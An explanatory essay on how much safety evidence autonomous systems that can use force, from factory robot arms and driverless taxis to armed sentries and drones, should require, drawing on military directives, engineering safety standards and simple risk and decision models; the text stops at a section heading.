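# How much proof of safety autonomous systems that can use force should need

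## Machines that can use force and the errors they make

An autonomous system is a machine that, once switched on, chooses and carries out physical actions without a person approving each one. A driverless car can run over a cyclist, and a gun that aims and fires by itself can kill someone its owners did not mean to shoot. Before a machine that can hurt people goes into use, a manufacturer, a regulator or a general has to decide how much evidence of its safety is enough. Engineers and soldiers often use the same words for different things, so some terms need defining first.

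Autonomy depends on who approves the action, so even a very simple machine can be highly autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, makes this point about weapons in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Most autonomous weapons at the time ran on simple rule-based software that compared a sensor reading with the stored signature of a missile or a radar. They differ from other weapons because the environment triggers them, so the soldier who switches one on does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

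Use of force means any physical action on a person or object that can injure, restrain, damage or kill. Four machines cover most of the range:

- a factory arm that picks parts out of a bin, plans its own movements and can crush a technician who steps into its reach;
- a driverless car that carries passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel;
- a security robot that patrols a warehouse at night and carries a stun device for use on intruders;
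- an armed sentry, which is a gun with cameras and a computer on the perimeter of a base, or its flying counterpart, a drone that searches an area for targets and dives on them.

Force is a by-product of what the arm and the car do. Any injury the car causes is therefore a failure, and an ideal car would never hit anyone. The security robot and the sentry are built to use force. Even an ideal sentry shoots people, so its safety depends on shooting only the right ones, which is harder to specify, let alone test, than never hitting anyone.

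American military policy follows roughly the same line. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both lethal and non-lethal force by weapon systems but excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore excludes an army's driverless truck but would probably cover a stun robot on an army base, even though the truck is more likely to kill someone by accident.

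### Who selects the target

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and reissued it in January 2023. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered another update within 90 days of 5 June 2026. No new text had become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use. They classify weapons by what the human operator does.

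A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous sentry gun may detect a figure at the fence, track it and aim, but it does not fire until a soldier has looked at the picture and picked the target. An autonomous weapon, once active, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", so an autonomous sentry can fire with nobody watching. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a supervised sentry fires unless the soldier stops it.

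Academic writers tend to speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online national security law journal Just Security, points out that these phrases only approximately match the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. The article also examines an ambiguity in the definitions. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks can count as such a group, but a whole model of tank cannot. If a swarm of drones is sent to attack a formation that scatters in the twenty minutes before they arrive, the directive leaves unclear whether the drones may search for single tanks nearby. The answer determines whether a person or a machine has selected the targets.

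The same machine can also fall into different categories depending on how it is operated. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on every engagement. Just Security concludes that the drone could be autonomous but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence needed depends on which way it is used. If a person approves each shot, testers have to study the person and the machine together. Without that approval, the machine's own errors directly affect what it hits.

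American policy requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets rules on testing and on approval by senior officials. It does not require a human decision before each engagement, though many people, including some senior officers, believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls an army colonel "simply wrong" for saying in 2021 that the policy required this.

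It is uncertain whether armies already use weapons that pick out targets with no human check. In 2019 the ICRC knew of none that attacked people directly without human authorisation; the sentries then in service selected human targets by themselves but needed a person's permission to fire. Since then Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find and strike targets on its own. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, is inconsistent on this point. It states in one passage that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator's help in the early 1990s, though a radar transmitter is far easier to recognise than a combatant.

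*Defining Autonomy* also argues that the definition should cover not only the weapon but also the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. If that is right, proving each drone safe would not be enough, because the worst mistake could happen in that software, where one bad assignment could send a whole group of drones to the wrong street.

A supervisor's usefulness depends on their chance to intervene. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs an understanding of the situation, enough time, and a working means of taking back control or switching the machine off. A soldier who watches one sentry across an empty field at noon may have all three. A soldier who watches twenty of them at night, with two seconds between detection and shot, has a stop button but little time or understanding of the situation. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much, which psychologists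 call automation bias, and this gets worse when the machine is nearly always right. Testers therefore have to measure whether supervision would prevent a given error, because the label "operator-supervised" describes only the system's design.

### Acting wrongly and failing to act

Any machine that must respond to some situations and not to others can act when it should not or fail to act when it should. The sentry can shoot a shepherd who has strayed up to the fence, or let an attacker through. Shooting the shepherd is a wrongful engagement, meaning force against a person or object that the operators did not intend as a target. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement", which also covers unacceptable levels of harm to bystanders around a legitimate target.

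For a given sentry, reducing how often it fires at harmless people tends to increase how often it fails to fire at attackers, and vice versa. Its software uses camera images to score how much an approaching figure resembles an attacker, and the gun fires when the score passes a threshold that engineers have set. Some harmless people score high because they are running or carrying a long tool, and some attackers score low because they are crawling or wearing civilian clothes. Because the scores overlap, no threshold cleanly separates the two groups.

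Invented numbers make the effect plain. Suppose 10,000 harmless people and 100 attackers approach the fence over some period. The scores of the harmless people average 0 and those of the attackers average 3, and both sets spread around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A better camera might lift the attackers' average to 4. The results follow from the shape of the curve:

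| Camera | Firing threshold | Harmless people shot, of 10,000 | Attackers let through, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1,587 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 228 | 16 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 13 | 50 |
| Better | 2 | 228 | 2 |
| Better | 3 | 13 | 16 |

With the ordinary camera, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 makes the sentry shoot 215 fewer harmless people but let 34 more attackers through. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. With the better camera and a threshold of 3, the sentry lets through no more attackers than it did with the ordinary camera at 2, and it shoots 13 harmless people instead of 228. More time to observe, or a fence that keeps shepherds at a distance, would help in a similar way.

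At a threshold of 2, nearly three out of four people the ordinary sentry shoots are harmless. It shoots only about 2% of the harmless people who approach, but they outnumber attackers by a hundred to one, so it shoots 228 of them and 84 attackers. A statement such as "98% accurate" is therefore close to meaningless unless we know what share of the people approaching the sentry are likely to be attackers.

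The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Never firing would prevent all wrongful engagements, but a sentry that never fires protects nobody, and the soldiers behind it may die. The definition is therefore reasonable, but someone still has to decide how many wrongful engagements are acceptable for how much protection.

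The other machines face the same trade-off, but which error is more dangerous varies. The factory arm has sensors that should halt it when a person comes near. Its dangerous error is failing to halt, because someone could lose a hand, whereas halting for a shadow loses only a few seconds of production. Engineers can therefore set the sensors to halt the arm at the slightest doubt. The security robot is closer to the sentry, because its needless action is to shock someone like a night cleaner. The car has no response that is safe in every case of doubt, since failing to brake for a child can kill the child, but braking hard for a plastic bag on a motorway can cause a pile-up.

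A human supervisor also changes the balance between the two kinds of error. A soldier who can only cancel an automated sentry's shots can prevent wrongful engagements but cannot make up for attackers the machine fails to detect, and a hesitant soldier will cancel some correct shots. Tests of a supervised machine should therefore include the supervisor and report both kinds of error.

### Three questions that people run together

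Arguments over whether a machine is "safe enough" often go wrong because the phrase hides three separate questions.

The sentry's safety is a question of fact, because in a given setting it has some true rate of wrongful engagement, whether or not anybody knows it. That rate depends on the setting, so a rate measured in clear desert air is a poor guide to performance in fog. The White House memorandum distinguishes reliability, which is performance without failure "under given conditions", from robustness, which is keeping up performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones. The ICRC adds predictability, which is how well people can predict what the machine will do in a particular situation. A sentry might rarely fail on average and still be unpredictable, because its operators can't tell when it will fail.

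How safe an autonomous system must be is a choice, so measurement cannot settle it. Somebody has to set a tolerable rate, which is the highest frequency of a given harmful error that a rule allows or a society accepts. The choice depends heavily on severity, which is how bad the outcome is when the error happens.

Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a machine's true error rate is below the tolerable one. Suppose two identical sentries guard identical fences, and one owner has tested the machine for a week while the other has ten years of careful records. The machines are equally safe, but only the second owner has good grounds for saying how safe they are. Those records might also show conclusively that the sentry shoots shepherds more often than is tolerable.

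Confusing how safe a weapon must be with how sure its reviewers must be leads to bad decisions. An official who worries that the tests were too short may insist on a lower error rate, which doesn't make the tests any longer. A manufacturer may present a clean six-month record as proof of the true error rate, when those months may just have been quiet. The directive uses separate terms for the two, "acceptable levels" for safety and "sufficient confidence" for the reviewers' certainty, but it doesn't put a number on either.

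Three further terms describe the work of gathering and judging evidence. Verification checks whether the machine meets its specification. Validation checks whether a machine built to that specification does what its users need where they will use it. Evaluation uses test results to judge how well the machine performs and whether that is good enough.

A sentry can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a sentry that always detects an upright adult with a rifle at 300 metres, as its specification requires, may still shoot local shepherds who carry long sticks. Evaluators then have to decide how much weight to give those deaths, and they cannot judge whether the result is good enough until someone has set a tolerable rate.

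## Severity of harm and the tolerable rate of error

The tolerable rate of error depends on severity because people will accept a machine bruising someone far more often than they will accept it killing someone. Severity is easy to confuse with probability, exposure and risk. Probability is the chance that the error happens in a given period of use. Exposure is the amount of use in which the error could hurt somebody, such as the hours an automated sentry spends switched on with people in range. *MIL-STD-882E*, the American military's standard for system safety, defines risk as the combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood. Replacing the sentry's rifle with a grenade launcher makes each wrongful engagement more severe but no more likely. Moving the fence it guards away from a footpath reduces exposure without changing severity.

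Suppose a society has decided how much harm from one kind of error it will accept in a year. The harm it should expect is the error rate per hour, multiplied by the hours of exposure, multiplied by the severity. Setting that equal to the accepted harm and solving for the rate gives the simplest rule:

tolerable rate per hour = accepted harm per year ÷ (severity × hours of exposure per year)

Severity here means the average harm per error, in the same unit as the accepted harm. If an error becomes ten times as severe, the tolerable rate falls to a tenth.

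An imaginary city has 10,000 driverless taxis that each drive 3,000 hours a year, or 30 million hours in all. The city will accept three deaths a year from taxis that fail to brake for a pedestrian. If the taxis drive only on slow streets, where one such failure in ten kills, the severity is 0.1 deaths per failure and the tolerable rate is 3 ÷ (0.1 × 30 million), or one failure per million hours. If they drive only on fast roads, where nearly every such failure kills, the tolerable rate falls to about one failure per 10 million hours.

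An army might run 125 autonomous sentries for 8,000 hours each a year, a million hours in total, and accept one wrongful death every ten years. If the sentries carry rifles that kill one person per wrongful engagement, the tolerable rate of wrongful engagements is 0.1 ÷ (1 × 1 million), or one per 10 million hours. If they carry grenade launchers that kill five people each time, the tolerable rate is one per 50 million hours, far more time than any test programme could run.

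Exposure can also be counted in encounters. If a harmless person approaches each sentry once every ten hours, the 125 sentries meet about 100,000 such people a year, and sentries that replace riflemen may shoot at most one in a million of them. The better camera described earlier, with its firing threshold at 3, shot 13 in 10,000, about 1,300 times the tolerable rate. Engineers could reach one in a million by raising the threshold to about 4.75, but the sentry would then let through 77 of every 100 attackers. A low tolerable rate can therefore rule out a weapon if every setting that meets it lets through too many attackers.

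The formula takes the accepted harm as given, though that is the politically difficult number to set. It also ties the tolerable error rate to the size of the fleet. If the army buys another 125 sentries and will still accept only one death in ten years, each sentry's error rate has to be halved. Regulators more often set a fixed rate per hour, so total harm grows with the fleet.

### How established fields set their limits

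Civil aviation comes closest to using the formula openly. American and European regulators require that any system failure that would bring down an airliner be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as about one in a billion flight hours or less. They derived the figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so the regulators aimed for no more than one system-caused disaster per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. The Federal Aviation Administration kept the figure when it revised its rule and guidance in 2024.

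The limit of one failure in a billion hours therefore applies to each type of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. Anyone who applies the number to a sentry should likewise divide the total tolerable rate among the types of failure, because a sentry can also shoot the wrong person for many different reasons. The guidance allows a failure that might kill a few passengers about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as one that kills everyone on board. The tolerable rate therefore falls roughly in proportion to the number of deaths. Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

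Factories and process plants mostly rely on IEC 61508, a family of International Electrotechnical Commission standards for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as the circuit that halts a robot arm. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million, and the allowed rate falls tenfold with each higher level. For a function that acts less than once a year, the levels limit how often it may fail when needed. At SIL 3, it may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, according to a table from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

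Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they will tolerate. Suppose an arm would crush someone once in ten years if it had no emergency stop, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The stop may then fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. The standard lets each industry set its own tolerable rate.

The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In a draft of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the lowest rate that anyone may claim for a single continuously working system is one dangerous failure per billion hours. The committee considered this the best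 that relatively complex systems can now achieve.

The same draft says that the probability of design mistakes in software, unlike that of parts wearing out, "cannot in general be quantified", yet a manufacturer that meets all the requirements may still claim the target rate. A SIL rating for software is thus mainly evidence of careful work, and nobody has measured the failure rate it implies. The draft also sorts artificial intelligence into three classes. It covers the first as ordinary software and the second with extra requirements from another document. It leaves out the algorithms of the third class, which engineers have no agreed way of showing to be safe, although the hardware that runs them can still have a SIL. A neural network that tells shepherds from attackers would probably belong to the second or third class.

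*MIL-STD-882E* dates from May 2012, and the current version is Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). A Pentagon working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard, as DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported, and may replace it with a revision F. The standard sorts each hazard by severity and probability and reads off a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The weapon's future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. An optional appendix gives example numbers for the probability levels, and these show how rare a mishap must be for its rating to drop to Medium:

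| Severity | What the mishap could cause | Probability needed for Medium or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Below 1 in 100 |
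| Negligible | A lesser injury, or a loss under $100,000 | Any |

Moving from Critical to Catastrophic multiplies the financial threshold by ten but divides the allowed probability by a thousand, so the table is much stricter about the worst outcomes than the simple formula would be. The probabilities also need a unit, since one in a million per shot is a very different requirement from one in a million per year of service. The standard lets each programme choose shots, flight hours, miles or another measure, so two weapons with the same rating may have quite different error rates.

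The probability that software will fail "cannot be based on historical data" as a pump's can, so engineers decide how much safety work it needs from the severity of the possible harm and the amount of control the software has. Where software could cause a death and nobody can step in to stop it, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If a person has to complete each command, with independent safeguards as backup, developers may skip analysing the code. Software that can cause only negligible harm needs only safety tests. A programme that leaves out the required work on the most critical software must record the risk as High.

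An autonomous sentry would fall in the strictest group. So would one supervised by an operator, because when someone could die, the rule is just as strict even if a human has time to intervene. The rule sets how thoroughly engineers must check the system and does not change the tolerable error rate, so it fits the argument for demanding more confidence when more is at stake. Reading the code is of limited use for a neural network, since most of its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers.

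Standards for robots that work beside people instead limit the severity of harm directly. The 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218, absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The specification limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body, based on measurements of when volunteers began to feel pain. A robot may clamp a finger with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but may press on a face with only 65 newtons. The limit for the hand is twice as high for a brief knock from which it can recoil.

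An arm that stays within these limits may touch a technician every day without injuring anyone. The limits assume the arm carries nothing sharp, because an arm within them can still do serious damage if it is holding a knife. A fast, heavy picking arm cannot stay within them at full speed, so it has to slow down or stop when someone comes near, and its safety then depends on how often it fails to do so. Taxis can likewise reduce the severity of harm by driving slowly.

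### When force is the purpose

Designers can reduce the harm that an armed sentry's mistakes do, but only so far, because a weapon has to be able to hurt people. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm asked for safety reviews to consider warheads with adjustable power, planned ways to abort after launch, and means of making a weapon harmless. Change 1 to the military standard, which followed from that plan, added a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property and, where practicable, the loss of services on which civilian life depends. Under that definition, a drone that hits a pumping station by mistake may do severe harm even if nobody is inside.

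The security robot's stun device usually leaves a night cleaner shaken and sore, but it can kill someone with a weak heart. An engineer who judges severity by the average outcome will therefore set a much higher tolerable rate of error than one who uses the worst. *MIL-STD-882E* classifies a mishap by what it "could result in", so a stun device that can occasionally kill goes into the top category, along with the sentry's rifle and a missile battery. That category covers both one death and five hundred. The scale separates trivial from serious hazards quite well for office equipment, but it puts nearly every weapon in the top category, regardless of how much harm each is likely to do. The standard allows programmes to use tailored tables if their service approves, and programmes for autonomous weapons probably should.

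The number of people harmed per error depends on what the weapon carries and how far it goes. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues count payload among the main sources of danger, since a cluster munition does more harm than a charge with a small blast radius. Range and endurance also matter, because operators hundreds of miles from a weapon know less about what is happening and have less time to react. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that one malfunction can set off a chain of unintended engagements.

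Software can cause a whole fleet to make the same mistake at once. If each of 1,000 drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking the wrong target, and the drones err independently, the army should expect one wrongful strike, and the chance of more than five is about one in 1,700. If instead all the drones share a fault that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, for instance because an unusual kind of dust confuses every camera, the expected number of wrongful strikes is still one, but the outcome is either none or a thousand. The simple formula gives both fleets the same tolerable rate per drone, but few commanders would regard them as equally safe.

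Escalation between states is even harder to include in the formula. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) lists unintentional escalation among the outcomes that safeguards should make unlikely, alongside civilian casualties, attacks on one's own side and force used too early. If an autonomous sentry on a tense border kills a soldier on the other side, the direct severity is one death. Suppose one such incident in 10,000 leads to a war that kills 50,000 people. The war then adds an average of five deaths to every incident, and the tolerable rate falls to a sixth of what it was. If the chance of war is one in 1,000, the war adds fifty deaths and the tolerable rate falls to about a fiftieth. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The chance of war depends on how a foreign government interprets the incident, which the sentry's testers cannot measure. For some weapons, the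 severity of an error may therefore be as uncertain as its probability.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Some regulators of chemical plants and other dangerous sites set stricter limits than the proportional rule. They use frequency-number curves, which show how often accidents at a site are likely to kill at least one person, at least ten, at least a hundred and so on. The regulator draws a limit on the graph, and the site's curve should stay below it.

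The slope of the limit expresses the regulator's attitude to large accidents. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive judged an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likelier than once in 5,000 years. The British practice is to extend such limits in proportion, so ten times the deaths means a tenth of the frequency. The Netherlands long used a steeper guideline, in which ten times the deaths means a hundredth of the frequency. Starting both rules from the same point shows how quickly they separate:

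| Deaths in one accident | Proportional limit | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 1 million years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1 billion years |

The Dutch approach amounts to dividing by the square of the severity in the formula. Its supporters argue that a hundred deaths in one afternoon do more damage than a hundred separate ones, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals, empty a village, and destroy public trust in an industry. Critics reply that each victim loses just as much either way. If a regulator spends its budget on preventing very rare disasters when the same money would prevent more deaths in ordinary accidents, more people die in total.

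The critics are right if a death count captures all the harm. For weapons, it often leaves out the most important harm, because a mistaken strike on a whole village may prolong a war or start one. A steeper limit is a crude way to allow for such effects when nobody can estimate them. But an analyst who has already included expected deaths from escalation in the severity should not also square the severity, since that would count the same harm twice. The fleet of drones with a shared fault is the clearest case for a steeper limit, because an average does not show the chance of a thousand wrongful strikes at once.

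### Risk thresholds for autonomous weapons

No international rule sets a tolerable rate for wrongful engagements. Blanchard and colleagues propose a way to set thresholds for whether a weapon, in a particular setting, should be banned, allowed under conditions or allowed broadly. They disagree in part with the ICRC, which wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Predictability is a matter of degree, and they argue that a highly unpredictable weapon with negligible effects might sometimes be acceptable. The severity of a weapon's effects would then help determine how much unpredictability to tolerate.

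One method first places a weapon in a table of severity against likelihood, then assesses how much risk the affected community will accept. The second step uses a formula from legal theory, which multiplies the weapon's interference with a principle, such as sparing civilians, by the weight of that principle, and divides the result by the importance of the military purpose times the weight of that purpose. If interference scores 4, military importance scores 2 and the two weights are equal, the ratio is 2, which favours restricting the weapon. An army in greater need would get a lower ratio and could accept more risk to civilians.

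Unlike the simple formula, this makes explicit that the accepted harm depends on what people get in return. The choice is contentious because the civilians at risk may get nothing. The paper assigns no values to the principles of the laws of war, because any numbers might look arbitrary, and leaves the decision to an international forum of governments, armed forces, humanitarian groups and others. It concedes that deciding who belongs to the relevant community is difficult.

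The illustrative table in the paper would not work for rare errors. It divides likelihood, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), into five equal bands, so the lowest runs up to one in five. The table rates "serious" harm, the second-worst grade, as a negligible risk in that band. Every tolerable rate worked out above would fall into the same band, along with rates many thousands of times higher. A usable table would need bands that shrink by factors of ten, like those in the military standard.

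Even a table with better bands can put risks in the wrong order. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and the categories of *MIL-STD-882E* provide an example. A hazard that would cost $10 million and has a probability of two in a million has an expected loss of $20, and the table rates it Serious. A hazard that would cost $9 million and has a probability of nine in 10,000 has an expected loss of $8,100, about 400 times as much, but the table rates it Medium. This happens because the first loss is just large enough to count as Catastrophic and the second is just too small, while both probabilities fall in a single band whose upper limit is a thousand times its lower limit. Dislike of large accidents cannot justify the ranking, because the two losses are nearly the same size.

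Blanchard and colleagues accept that such tables have faults but consider them effective for choosing safety measures if refined. One refinement lets a value belong partly to two neighbouring categories, so the change at the boundary is less abrupt. Another replaces the boxes with continuous scales and shows the uncertainty of each estimate as a band. A third grades the knowledge behind each estimate, so that an error judged unlikely on weak evidence may count the same as a more likely error that experts understand well. *MIL-STD-882E* itself describes representative figures, where available, as generally preferable to verbal categories.

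The defence is reasonable for a first sorting of hundreds of hazards, most of which are far from any boundary. It is much weaker when the table is used to decide whether a weapon goes into service. Continuous scales would rank the two example hazards correctly, but they still need an estimate of each probability, and nobody has good estimates for the rarest errors of a new weapon.

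## Why worse possible harm calls for more proof

When nobody has a good estimate of how often a new machine will make its worst mistakes, the official who approves it may be approving a dangerous one. The case for demanding more proof when more harm is possible starts from that risk. It has four premises:

1. Before a machine goes into use, nobody knows its true error rate.
2. Approving an unsafe machine costs more when its errors are more severe.
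3. Testing makes officials less likely to approve an unsafe machine.
4. Most of the people exposed to the machine never agreed to the risk, so whoever deploys it must supply the proof.

If all four premises are true, a machine whose errors do more harm needs a lower error rate, and reviewers also need to be surer that it has one. The lower rate already follows from dividing the accepted harm by the severity of an error, but the need for greater certainty depends on the premises, and each of them has exceptions.

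### What nobody knows before release

In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how rarely they kill or injure people. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far, so test-driving alone could not establish this before the cars went on sale.

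AI-enabled weapons are even harder to test. Regan and Davidovic (2023) point out in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that such weapons perform very complex tasks in unpredictable places and do not always respond the same way. Testers would have to try an immense, if not infinite, range of situations.

However, engineers understand some systems better than others. They know a good deal about a factory arm that physically cannot press hard enough to injure anyone, even without a long operating record. A drone that compares radar signals with a stored list is easier to assess than one that uses a neural network to tell shepherds from attackers. The premise of ignorance is strongest for learned software in a new setting, and a regulator who applied it equally to every machine would require a lot of unnecessary testing.

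### What a wrong approval costs

A small decision model shows how severity affects the certainty required. Suppose a machine is either safe, meaning that it meets its tolerable rate, or unsafe. Using a safe one brings a benefit B, compared with not using it. Using an unsafe one brings a net loss L, after subtracting whatever good it does. If p is the probability that the machine is unsafe, the average result of deploying it is

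(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive only if p is below B/(B + L).

| Loss if unsafe | Highest acceptable probability that the machine is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| 10 times the benefit | 9% |
| 100 times the benefit | 1% |
| 1,000 times the benefit | 0.1% |

When the possible loss is much larger than the benefit, making the loss ten times larger cuts the acceptable doubt about safety to about a tenth. This follows from average outcomes alone, without assuming any special dislike of disasters.

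For new software, more severe errors call for more proof as well as a lower tolerable rate. Suppose two sentries, one with a rifle and one with a grenade launcher, share a camera with a hidden fault that makes shepherds with sticks look like riflemen. The second sentry's tolerable rate is five times stricter, but the fault makes both fire equally often. The grenade launcher kills five times as many people, so L is about five times larger. Requiring more proof would count severity twice only if the machine could not plausibly exceed its tolerable rate by more than a small margin. A machine that exceeds its rate by a tenth does a tenth more harm than people accepted, whatever the severity of each error. New software could plausibly exceed its rate by far more.

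In the model, the limit depends on the ratio of loss to benefit, not on severity alone. If the grenade launcher also saves five times as many soldiers, the limit stays the same. The possible loss, L, also depends on how soon someone can stop the machine. A taxi company can take its fleet off the road after a few suspicious crashes, but an army may be unable to call back a drone swarm that has already attacked. Greater severity therefore requires more confidence only when the possible loss grows faster than the benefit.

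### What testing buys

Suppose engineers think a new sentry has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the loss would be 10 times the benefit. The limit is 9%, so they shouldn't deploy it yet. They design a trial that safe sentries pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 sentries like this, 800 would be safe, and 760 of those would pass. The other 200 would be unsafe, and 60 of those would pass. A sentry that passes therefore has a 60 in 820 chance of being unsafe, or about 7%, which is below the limit, so the engineers can deploy it.

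If the loss were 1,000 times the benefit, 7% would be far too high, and the engineers would need to get below 0.1%. That would take a trial that unsafe sentries pass only about 0.38% of the time. For the smaller loss, a trial that they pass 38% of the time would have been enough. A loss a hundred times larger therefore calls for a trial that lets through a hundredth as many unsafe sentries.

In practice, nobody knows that an unsafe sentry passes 30% of the time. A trial can only catch faults that its conditions bring out, so repeating it a thousand times in clear weather won't reveal a fault that appears only in fog. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the example of the Switchblade, an attack drone that the Pentagon fielded quickly under its Replicator programme. Its initial testing was too limited to prepare it for the heavy electronic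 jamming in Ukraine, where it underperformed. Officials who treat a pass in a narrow trial as proof that a system is safe in general may be worse off than officials who know they have no evidence.

Steckler's account of THAAD, an American missile defence system, shows how testing can keep a faulty weapon out of service. Lockheed, the army's contractor, began tests in 1995, and years of failures followed, which the company later attributed to rushed development and poor quality control. The first THAAD system did not enter service until 2008, but fielding the early version would have given soldiers a defence that didn't work.

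Testing also costs money. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21% of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. Another month of trials is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected loss than it costs, so testers of a low-force factory arm can reasonably stop long before testers of an armed sentry.

### Who has to supply the proof

People exposed to these machines differ widely in how far they have agreed to the risk. A technician who works beside a factory arm is trained and paid for the job. A shepherd who walks past an autonomous sentry has not agreed to any risk, nor has a cyclist who shares the road with a driverless taxi. American safety advocates argued on these grounds that public roads should not serve as test tracks for private companies, according to Streetsblog SF's *Advocates call on Congress to put the brakes on reckless autonomous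 vehicle* (2023).

The deployer has the data, chooses where the machine operates and collects most of the benefit. These are better reasons for giving it the burden of proof than lack of consent, which is not enough on its own. Cyclists never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, yet governments license teenagers to drive after a short test.

In the decision model, incentives are another reason to require more proof. Suppose a company receives the whole benefit of its machine but would pay only a tenth of the loss, because courts award too little or victims never sue. If the loss is 10 times the benefit, the company's share of the loss equals its benefit, so it gains on average whenever the chance that the machine is unsafe is below 50%. When everybody's losses are counted, the limit is 9%. Even honest engineers at the company can therefore accept much weaker evidence than the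 neighbours should.

American car regulation often leaves the public exposed to risk while evidence about safety is still being gathered. The federal regulator's safety standards are designed mainly around human-driven vehicles, and it uses investigations and recalls to evaluate automated ones (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Investigations usually start only after an incident. That can work when each failure does limited harm and the maker can fix the software quickly, but it's a poor arrangement for a machine whose first failure might kill fifty people.

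Lack of consent is an objection to delay as well as to early deployment. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver while regulators wait for better evidence about driverless cars did not agree to that risk either. Still, many people think it is worse to impose a new danger on someone than to leave an old one in place. Giving newly imposed deaths extra weight in the model accounts for this view. If each one counts double, the 9% limit falls to about 5%.

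### What can rise with severity

Reviewers who want more proof can raise four separate requirements:

- The safety level is the tolerable rate of error.
- Confidence has a rough minimum, because B/(B + L) limits the acceptable doubt.
- Breadth is the range of conditions that testers try, such as fog, jamming, crowds and people carrying unusual objects.
- Independence is the assessor's distance from anyone who gains by approval. The maker's own engineers have the least, and an outside body with no stake in the sale has the most.

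Raising one of these does little to make up for neglecting another. A sentry maker could run enough trials on clear days to be almost certain of the error rate in that weather, and still learn nothing about the error rate in fog. An independent laboratory that repeated the same trials wouldn't learn it either. Regan and Davidovic add that when the risks are especially high, testers should prefer data from actual conditions to data from simulations. This would make the range of tested conditions more realistic as well as wider.

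Steckler also thinks that testing should scale with the system, partly according to its complexity and price. He writes that advanced fighter aircraft probably need years of careful evaluation, while armies can try out cheap, expendable drones in the field and update them quickly. This approach is sensible if the main worry is losing the machine, but less so if it is wrongful engagement, because a cheap drone that attacks the wrong house can kill as many people as an expensive one with the same warhead.

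### The cost of waiting

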